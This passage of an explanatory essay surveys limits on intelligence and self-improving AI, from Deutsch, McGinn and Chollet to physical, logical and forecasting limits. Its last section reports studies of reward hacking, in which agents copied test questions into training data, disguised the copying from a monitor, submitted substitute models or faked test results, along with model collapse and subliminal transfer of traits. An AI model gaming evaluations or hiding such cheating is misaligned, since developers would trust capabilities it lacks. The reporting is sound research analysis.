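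3. Scientists can also infer things that they cannot see, such as molecules. But they do this to explain what they observe, and they can explain everything they observe in a brain without mentioning consciousness.

If McGinn is right, more intelligence alone would not help. He writes that descendants with much larger brains would be just as stuck if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that could solve the problem would have to be very different from a human one. An AI system might have such a mind, but its explanation would depend on concepts that people could not form.

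Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that this argument shows at most that the answer would never make intuitive sense to people, who could still find the true theory and use it. Physicists can calculate how a particle behaves when it is in two places at once, whether or not anyone can picture this. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to truth. People once felt they understood why the sun went round the earth, and mathematicians felt they understood Kempe's flawed proof.

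McGinn had considered a similar view and rejected it. He thought people lack the missing concept itself, not just a feeling of comfort with it, because the mystery would disappear if God gave them the concept. But to show that they can never get it, he would have to rule out everything future science might come up with, and Vlerick and Boudry are right that he does not. They add that their objection does not prove that human minds can understand every truth either. The objection describes a position that AI might often put people in, where they can test and use a true theory but cannot grasp it.

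### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that AI could have thoughts that are closed to people. He regards people as "universal explainers", who can explain anything that anyone can explain. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues as follows:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other computer.
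3. The human brain is a computer of this kind.
4. So people can think anything that an AI system can think, if they have enough time and memory.
5. Technology can provide both.

Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* describes Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. This supports the first step because the brain's activity is a physical process.

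The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, an essay on Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, defends Rees by arguing that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes.

Deutsch responded to Rees in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel. If some kind of thought needed special hardware, he said, that hardware would itself be a computer, so engineers could build a device that did the same job and connect it to a human brain. He also argued that anyone who calls a problem insoluble has to explain why, since otherwise they could say the same of any problem. This second argument works better against Rees, who only raises a possibility, than against McGinn, who gives a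 reason.

A stronger objection to Deutsch is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Suppose an AI system performs a hundred billion arithmetic steps to produce each word of an explanation. A person could in principle do the same steps with pencil and paper, but at one step a second the first word would take more than 3,000 years, and the person would still not understand the explanation. One commenter in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that in such a case the understanding must belong to the person and the pencil together, not to the person's brain. Another points out that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, so limited memory also limits which theories a mind can hold.

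Deutsch can reply that understanding takes less memory than this suggests. His book *The Fabric of Reality* points out that astronomers understand the motions of the planets without memorising the observations, because one fairly simple theory covers them all. That works when a short theory exists, but the four-colour theorem may not have a short explanation. His other reply is that new hardware could become part of a person's mind. The LessWrong commenter who wrote about the pencil agrees that a version of himself gradually extended in this way could come to understand anything. But he thinks that future self could not explain it to his present self, just as he could not have explained advanced physics to himself in kindergarten.

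So Deutsch could be right about what people might eventually become, even if people living at the time of a discovery could not understand it. He told Patel that having no limit in principle doesn't guarantee that people will get anywhere.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experiments can partly answer whether people can learn from a system that is better than they are. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play far better than any person without using human games.

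The researchers first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network, which represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. They compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered, and searched for simple patterns in the numbers that were consistently stronger along the preferred line. They treated each pattern they found as a candidate concept.

For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it, then tested whether training that version on example positions helped it find the right moves in new ones. This step eliminated about 98% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27% of the rest because those concepts matched human games at least as well as AlphaZero's own.

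Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three phases:

1. They solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions, but without any explanation in words.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
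|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because results that varied this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Even with that larger error, the gain would be hard to explain by luck alone.

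The cause of the gain is less clear because no comparison group studied other positions. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or they may just have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers raise. Solving a position meant choosing AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster could score well by imitating its style without understanding the reasons for its moves.

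In some positions, people can explain AlphaZero's choice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the good square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. A chess player can follow this explanation and would know when the sacrifice doesn't work. But the researchers found it hard to put into words what the different puzzles for one concept had in common, so the grandmasters may have learned to use ideas that nobody can yet state.

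The experiment is good evidence that a machine can teach the best human experts something new. It does not show how much of a machine's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that looked teachable. The discarded candidates don't show this either, since many may have been familiar ideas or patterns that fitted only one position.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because the rules are fixed, the strength of a move is easy to test, and people have studied the game for centuries. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network, although it had trained without any human games. An AI system working on particle physics might share fewer concepts with physicists, and Schut and colleagues note that teaching in other fields may require new language.

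### Will there still be experts?

The pupils in that experiment were the strongest players in the world, and beginners would probably have learned much less from the same positions. People also need expertise to notice that a formal statement is wrong or to see that a discovery matters. They normally build that expertise by solving problems themselves, and AI may take over the problems they would have learned from.

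The evidence on this comes mostly from work other than research. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous 28.4% of the time before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have become less attentive or less skilled when working without AI. But the study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so differences in patients or workload could also explain part of the fall.

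In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the other group, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The experiment measured learning in one short session, not the loss of skills people already had, and a scientist who works with AI for years may adapt. Chess players have trained with machines stronger than themselves for decades without forgetting how to play, but they also have to compete without help, which most researchers do not.

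How people use AI may matter as much as how often they use it. In the programming experiment, participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better in the quiz than those who only had it write code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

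## What limits intelligence, and what can no intelligence find out?

Some questions that people can't answer are also beyond any machine. Physics limits how much a computer can calculate, logic rules out general methods for solving certain problems, and some information has been lost or will never reach us. Intelligence may also reach a level beyond which further gains are of little use. The most important question for recursive self-improvement is how far these limits are above what people can already do.

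### Can a mind get far by improving itself?

François Chollet, an AI researcher best known at the time for the programming tool Keras, argued in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that Good's scenario misunderstands what intelligence is:

1. Every known intelligent system is specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being a human.
2. A brain develops its abilities only in a suitable body, environment and culture. A clever child who grew up alone in the jungle would not learn to read or do mathematics.
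3. Most of what people can do comes from books, tools and institutions that civilisation has accumulated. People with very high IQs rarely gain exceptional power over their surroundings, so brains are not the main bottleneck.
4. Civilisation as a whole builds AI. A single AI system could no more build a better one alone than a single person could.
5. Civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, and its progress is roughly linear, because bottlenecks and counter-reactions absorb each gain.

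To support the first step, Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats random guessing when its results are averaged over all possible problems. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky points out that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would reveal nothing about the next toss, but in the real world that coin is probably biased.

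Some methods are also more general than others in a world with patterns. One rule might always give heads a 73% chance. A better rule, from the mathematician Laplace, estimates the chance of heads by adding one to the number of heads so far and dividing by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 67%, and it works for a coin with any bias. A person is more general still. If the tosses went heads, tails, tails, over and over, a person would soon predict each one, while the estimate from Laplace's rule would only approach one in three.

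The argument that intelligence depends on culture is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go from scratch in three days and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game. But Go has a few fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times, which isn't possible in medicine or diplomacy. Language models avoid the objection in a different way. They learn from an enormous record of human culture, so they start with much of what the child in the jungle lacks.

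In his point about IQ, Chollet assumes that differences between people show what more intelligence would do. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all about the same size and design, so we can't infer much from the careers of geniuses about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. Similarly, the failure of even the cleverest chimpanzee to build a rocket is not evidence that humans can't build one.

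The two sides are closer on the last step than Chollet's title suggests. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames badly run institutions and notes that the world economy has grown exponentially. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives people great influence. But he thinks science accelerates because it uses its own results, as when quantum physics leads to better computers, which then simulate physics. Chollet accepts, in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, that people could speed science up, but he expects that improving one part of the system would soon make another part the bottleneck.

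Yudkowsky also expects bottlenecks. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers to experiment on, progress might be 50 times as fast. Neither man has measurements to support his view. Chollet's argument is good reason to expect a speed-up much smaller than the increase in thinking speed, but it does not rule out a large one.

### How high is the ceiling?

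Chollet has since put the case differently, in a post that Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and criticises. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning how efficiently a system turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. This ratio has a best possible value, so increasing intelligence is like "making the ball rounder", and once the ball is nearly round, further work hardly changes it. Chollet thinks people are already close to the best possible value.

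Theory supports the claim that a best value exists. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical design for a perfect learner. It considers every world that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can produce. It rules out worlds that conflict with its observations, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across the remaining worlds. No other system can do better on average over those worlds with the same weights. But no computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. Real systems can approach its performance, but the simplest methods need enormous increases in computing power for small gains.

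None of this shows that people are near the upper limit of intelligence. Towell objects that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Notes don't remove this restriction, because a person with 500 facts on paper still has to combine them a few at a time. He gives the example of protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another. People had struggled with the problem for decades before AlphaFold succeeded.

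AlphaFold may not have learned more from each known structure than a biologist would, but it could still do something that no biologist could. Something similar happened with ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well a system learns from a few examples. Towell puts the human score at about 85%, and AI systems were well behind when he wrote. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original version by July 2026. The model had trained on far more material than any person could read, so its score is weak evidence of how efficiently it learns. Even if people are near a ceiling on learning efficiency, a less efficient learner with more data, memory and speed can overtake them.

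There may also be no single ceiling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) against placing minds on one scale, because AI can combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make. One skill could then stop improving while another kept improving. According to *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, progress may run into plateaus, but there is no reason to expect them near human ability, since brains have restrictions that computers lack.

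Watching AI improve will not reveal where a ceiling is until the systems are fairly close to it. Ord gives the standard equation for growth that levels off:

growth rate = k × (1 − A/K)

A is the current level, K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the growth rate is 99% of k. If the ceiling were a hundred times as high, the growth rate would be 99.99% of k. No realistic measurement could distinguish the two cases, even though the second has about a hundred times as much room left to grow.

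### When nobody can tell what counts as better

A self-improvement loop could stop far below any theoretical ceiling if there were no longer any way to tell which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem. Developers need scores that rise as systems improve, but AI systems are reaching top scores on existing tests faster and faster. Once they are better than every human expert, people will struggle to write harder questions or judge the answers quickly enough. Strong pressure to raise a flawed score also encourages reward hacking.

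Current language models already show limits to self-improvement on a small scale. According to the research that Zhang and colleagues review, a model that criticises and revises its own answers usually stops improving after a few rounds. Without outside information about which answers are right, revision often makes them worse. Models trained on the output of earlier models can also produce less varied output with each generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved over 80 rounds, but it tested each version on real programming problems.

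Games provide feedback that does not run out in this way, since an opponent can improve along with the player. Genewein and colleagues suggest building similar contests for AI, or judging systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Feedback from such goals would be hard to exhaust, but it would be infrequent and noisy. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that the related shortage of training data will slow an intelligence explosion without stopping the acceleration.

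Learning from human material might also keep a system within human ideas. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation. It would need to form new concepts from measurements and check them against the world, so its progress would depend on the pace of experiments.

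People, too, needed more than thought to get from Newton to Einstein, and it took them more than two centuries. AlphaZero's new chess concepts show that a program can go beyond human ideas, at least where it can test new ideas as quickly as it can in chess. Genewein and colleagues add that a large group of AI systems might achieve far more than people even if each system stayed near human level.

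### How much can a kilogram of matter compute?

Physics limits the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The difference between the two starting states cannot simply vanish, so it ends up in the surroundings as heat. The minimum is:

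energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the result is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. A computer could in principle avoid this energy loss by never erasing anything, but it would have to undo its intermediate steps instead of deleting them.

A human brain uses about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, that power could erase 7×10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erased a thousand bits, a 20-watt computer could do 7×10¹⁸ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence on the brain in 2020 and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match it. Physics therefore seems to allow a machine that does thousands of times as much computing as a brain on the same power. Existing chip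 technology may stop improving well before that point. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that it could become only about 200 times as energy-efficient as it was then.

Another limit applies to speed. The more energy a physical system has, the faster it can change from one distinct state to another. The physicist Seth Lloyd used this in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000) to calculate the most that a kilogram of matter could do:

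operations per second = 4 × E ÷ h

E is the kilogram's total energy from E = mc², about 9×10¹⁶ joules, and h is Planck's constant, 6.6×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. This gives about 5×10⁵⁰ operations a second. Nobody knows how to build such a computer. It would have to turn its whole mass into energy and would be far hotter than the centre of the Sun.

Even this machine could not check every possibility in some puzzles that look small. If it ran for the age of the universe, about 4.4×10¹⁷ seconds, it would perform about 2.4×10⁶⁸ operations, or 2²²⁷. A puzzle with 300 on-off switches has 2³⁰⁰ settings. At one setting per operation, the machine would test about one in 10²² of them.

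A machine would need about 12% of the Moon's mass to try all 2³⁰⁰ settings of 300 switches in the age of the universe. Each additional switch doubles the work, so with 500 switches, even all the matter in the observable universe would be far too little.

These figures only rule out trying the settings one by one. If every condition in the puzzle involves two switches, an ordinary computer can solve it almost instantly by following the consequences of each choice. If the conditions involve three switches, a method published in 2019 needs at most around 1.307³⁰⁰ steps, or 10³⁵, compared with 10⁹⁰ settings. OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, if it holds up, would mean that the work grows even more slowly as puzzles like this get larger. Even if the puzzle offered no clues, a quantum computer could search the settings in roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps, the square root of their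 number, which is well within the kilogram machine's total.

Approximate answers often make the limit less important. Genewein and colleagues point out that no computer will play provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible games is too large. Yet chess programs beat every human after examining a tiny part of the tree. To show that a superintelligence could never do a particular useful task, one would have to show that even good approximations are out of reach. Theorists have few results of this kind, and for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to try.

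### What logic forbids

For some problems, no amount of computing power is enough. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program, D, that runs H on D's own code, then runs for ever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

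Some predictions about people fail for a similar reason. If a person has decided to raise whichever hand they are told they won't raise, nobody can correctly tell them which hand they will raise. An observer who keeps the prediction secret may still get it right.

Turing's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program will stop, but people can still settle particular cases. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge did this for the simplest kind of theoretical computer with five internal states. It proved which of the nearly 17 trillion such machines stop when they start with a blank memory, and found that the slowest one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

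Gödel had proved a related limit on mathematics in 1931. If a computer could check a list of axioms, and the list is strong enough for basic arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction, then some true statements about whole numbers do not follow from it. One of them amounts to the claim that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians can add that claim as a new axiom, but other truths will not follow from the longer list. A superintelligence might have better reasons than people for accepting new axioms, but however many it added, some truths would still not follow from them.

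Some people have argued from Gödel's theorem that machines cannot match human intelligence. The usual reply, which MIRI repeats, is to ask why the argument doesn't rule out human intelligence as well. People would escape the theorem only if no computer could imitate their reasoning. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed this, but it is a minority view.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for every program. For example, no general method can determine whether a program ever outputs the number 7. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar theorem about whether a change to a self-improving system is an improvement.

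Engineers still prove useful facts about particular programs, often by writing the programs in a way that makes the proof easier. A checking program can also avoid all mistakes if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Rice's theorem only means that any such checker will have to give that answer for some programs.

These theorems about programs assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so running it until it stops or repeats a state would show whether it ever stops. But even 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so for real machines the main obstacle is usually the time a complete check would take.

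### How far ahead could anyone predict the weather?

Forecasts can fail even when the laws are known and the computer is fast enough, because nobody can measure the starting point exactly. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by 15 days, because the errors would need ten more doublings to grow as large (2¹⁰ is about a thousand). The next thousandfold improvement would add another 15 days. To add a year, meteorologists would need measurements about 10⁷³ times more accurate.

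On these assumptions, better measurements always help at least a little. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969) that the real atmosphere may be harder to predict. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. They then spread to larger and larger features until the whole forecast is wrong.

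Suppose meteorologists keep halving the size of the smallest feature they can measure, and the first halving adds three days to the forecast. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz modelled, each further halving adds about 63% as much time as the one before, so the second adds 1.9 days and the third 1.2. Infinitely many halvings would add a total of only about eight days. Lorenz estimated that individual clouds were predictable for about an hour, the storm systems on a weather map for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

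Meteorologists often put the practical limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim questioned this figure in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting model trained on past weather. For two forecasts a day throughout 2020, they compared GraphCast's output with the actual weather, then made small changes to the starting conditions to reduce the error. These changes cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained somewhat useful for more than 30 days.

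Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to choose the starting conditions. They wanted to know whether better starting conditions could in principle allow much longer forecasts. But some of their changes to the starting conditions may have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting measurement errors. When they put the same starting conditions into another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the forecast error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days.

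A further reason for caution comes from 2023, when Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather with extremely small errors in the starting conditions. Such errors grow very fast at first in conventional physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument requires, but they did not in Pangu-Weather. If GraphCast has the same weakness, it leaves out the process that would impose a limit. The 2025 result is a good reason to doubt that the limit is exactly two weeks, but it does not show that there is no limit.

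Lorenz's limit also allows forecasts of averages and probabilities. Anyone can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular afternoon next July.

### Information that is gone or out of reach

A mind can only draw conclusions from the traces that events leave behind. Suppose someone writes down 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", then tosses a coin and swaps the digit if it lands heads. If nobody remembers the toss, the digit on the paper reveals nothing about the answer, and even a superintelligence could only guess. Cryptographers use this method for whole messages, with a separate random choice for every digit, and the mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the result is unbreakable without the list of choices. With most other encryption, the scrambled message does determine the original, which stays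 secret only because the search for it would take too long.

Nature also destroys records. DNA breaks down over time, and the oldest that scientists have read is about two million years old. The last *Tyrannosaurus* died 66 million years ago. An AI system might work out parts of the *Tyrannosaurus* genome by comparing birds and crocodiles, but many genomes would fit the evidence.

Some information that seems lost is only hard to read. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD charred a library of scrolls at Herculaneum so badly that they fall apart when anyone tries to unroll them. In 2023 researchers used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages from one that was still rolled up. A more capable system could probably recover a good deal that people now regard as lost, as long as some trace of it survives.

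Other information exists but will never reach the Earth, because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Light that now leaves a galaxy more than about 17 billion light-years away, for example, will never get here. And according to the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing in a radioactive atom determines when it will decay, so even a better instrument couldn't predict the moment.

### Whatever physics allows

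Deutsch, who regards people as universal explainers, draws an optimistic conclusion from the idea that physics sets the only real limits. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that anything the laws of physics do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Take some change in the physical world, such as stopping a person from ageing. Suppose that no law of physics forbids it, but that nobody could achieve it whatever they knew.
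2. Then it would be a regular fact about nature that all attempts fail.
3. A regularity of that kind is itself a law of physics, or follows from one.
4. So a law of physics forbids the change after all, which contradicts the first step.

Many historical examples fit the claim. Yudkowsky mentions that somebody in 1517 would not have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. The laws of physics were the same as they are now.

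But "the right knowledge" may be impossible to get. Anyone who had the result of the forgotten coin toss could read the digit. No law of physics forbids a person from knowing that result, but nobody can recover it. In other cases, finding the knowledge might take a search too long for any computer. Deutsch's claim is only about what people could do once they had the knowledge.

So the claim doesn't show that AI will cure ageing, though the known limits don't rule it out. Genewein and colleagues make this point about their own list of limits, which covers physics, logic, complexity and ignorance. None of these limits settles whether a superintelligence could restore the climate or simulate a human brain.

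A few limits lie close to present human ability, so even a vastly more intelligent system could improve on people only slightly in those areas. Useful daily weather forecasts already reach about ten days, and the traditional estimate of the limit is two weeks. A signal takes about 59 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back through one of the fastest cables, and the speed of light sets a minimum of about 36.

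Most of the work that people hope or fear AI will do is not of this kind. No known physical law stops engineers from finding much better materials or doctors from treating most diseases. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, while the longest confirmed human life is 122, so physics allows a mammal to live longer than people do. These distant limits also don't protect people from harm. Yudkowsky compares relying on them to arguing that a supernova is safe because its heat is finite.

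## How can a mistake grow as AI systems build their successors?

An AI system that helps build its successor can pass on its flaws as well as its abilities. It might cheat on the test developers use to choose a successor, or write training data that carries its habits. If copies of the same system check the work, they may all overlook the same faults. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might change its successor on purpose. Whether small flaws grow depends on how much of each flaw the next generation inherits and how much anyone removes first.

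### Cheating while training another model

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) observed reward hacking in agents doing part of an AI developer's job, turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours and one powerful chip to raise a small raw model's score on a benchmark. The rules forbade training on the test questions or handing in a different model. Another AI system searched the agents' files for violations, and any run it flagged received the raw model's score.

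Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained. It also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In some runs it copied test questions into the training data. In one, it changed only the function names in the copied questions, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed repeatedly at training and then submitted a ready-made model.

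In a self-improvement loop, developers might use the new model for the next round of research. A model that had memorised the test would seem more capable than it was, and its developers might trust it with work it could not do. The Darwin Gödel Machine's faked test results could have misled people in the same way. The habit of cheating can also spread. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* that cheating is the most efficient solution to many training tasks, which teaches a model "that cheating is good".

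Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their own results are mixed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags at all. Other studies also disagree:

- *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models relied less on tricks that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, although no model avoided them completely.
- *EvilGenie* (2025) found less cheating in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks.
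- *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that a very small model cheated at a rate of only 8%, compared with at least 48% for larger models trained to follow instructions.

These results are compatible if a system needs some ability to find a loophole, but more ability also makes it easier to do the task as intended. Suppose a system proposes ten changes that improve its successor and ten that only exploit a flaw in the test. If the developer accepts everything that passes, half of the accepted changes are real improvements. A stronger system might find twice as many real improvements but five times as many exploits, so 20 of the 70 accepted changes, or 29%, would be real improvements. If it instead found five times as many real improvements and twice as many exploits, the share would be 71%.

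Whether a model cheats also depends heavily on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), but its successor, Opus 4.6, cheated in 76% of runs on *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). *BAITBENCH* tested seven agents on building models that predict a number or a label from a table of data, with a shortcut planted in each table. In one task, the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up each user's past results instead of learning a general rule. This worked on the public test but failed on a hidden one with new users.

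The agents cheated in 57% of runs overall. Half of the runs included an explicit warning against such shortcuts, which lowered the rate only from 60% to 54%. The runs without the warning are weaker evidence of bad behaviour, because the agents had been told only to get the best public score.

Cheating may also persist once it starts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had agents play a series of games, and agents that had already cheated were much more likely to cheat again in the same series. They may have learned the trick from their own record of earlier games. But some series may have been easier to cheat in, which would produce the same pattern.

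### Learning from a predecessor's output

A successor that learns from text its predecessor wrote may lose some of the predecessor's information. Suppose that 1% of a model's texts mention a rare disease, and that each new model learns about diseases only from 100 texts by the previous model. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease. In that case, the next model has no information about it, and neither do any later models, because each learns about diseases only from the model before it.

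Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this loss "model collapse" in 2023. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts their analysis of an extreme case in which each "model" is just a bell curve fitted to samples from the previous one. The curve's spread eventually shrinks to zero, so every sample is the same.

The early experiments mostly threw away the old data in each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. Models of several kinds and sizes got worse when new data replaced the old but avoided collapse when the data accumulated. The researchers also proved that, for a simple type of model, accumulating data keeps the error below a fixed limit however many generations there are.

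The total error can stay limited if each generation adds its data to the data from earlier generations. The newest batch then makes up roughly 1/n of the data in generation n. If each batch adds an error proportional to the square of its share, the total error, as a multiple of the first, is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites arguments that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that developers may need to add fresh real data in every generation. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that even a tiny share of AI-written data can stop a model from benefiting from a larger training set. Researchers disagree partly about what counts as collapse, since an error that stays below a limit can still be larger than it would have been with human data alone.

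Developers can keep their original human text, and in mathematics and programming they can check AI-written answers before training on them. Model collapse is therefore a greater danger in subjects where nobody can tell good output from bad. People can also look for signs of it by measuring whether a model's output is becoming less varied.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Some inherited traits leave no sign that a person could see in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment:

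1. The researchers tell a language model, the "teacher", that it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and remove any answers that refer to owls.
3. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it now prefers owls.

Training on a teacher model's output can have a large effect on a student model's preferences. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that preferred wolves. In one version of the experiment, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

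In Blank and colleagues' explanation, the instruction to love owls shifts the numbers inside the teacher's network in a particular direction, which slightly changes the lists it writes. As the student learns to write similar lists, training shifts its network in the same direction. The student is a copy of the same model, so the shift makes it love owls too. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but left the instruction in place, the students hardly acquired the trait. When they added the shift without the instruction, the students did acquire it.

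This account also explains why the teacher and student normally have to start from the same base model. Another model would represent owls differently, so imitating the teacher's numbers would not move it towards owls. Cloud's team had found no transfer between models that began training from different random settings.

The condition is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment thousands of times with small models that differed in their random starting settings, the order of their training data, or both. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. The table shows the share of students that preferred the animal more than every control did, and those students' gain over their matched controls.

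| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting settings, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting settings, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

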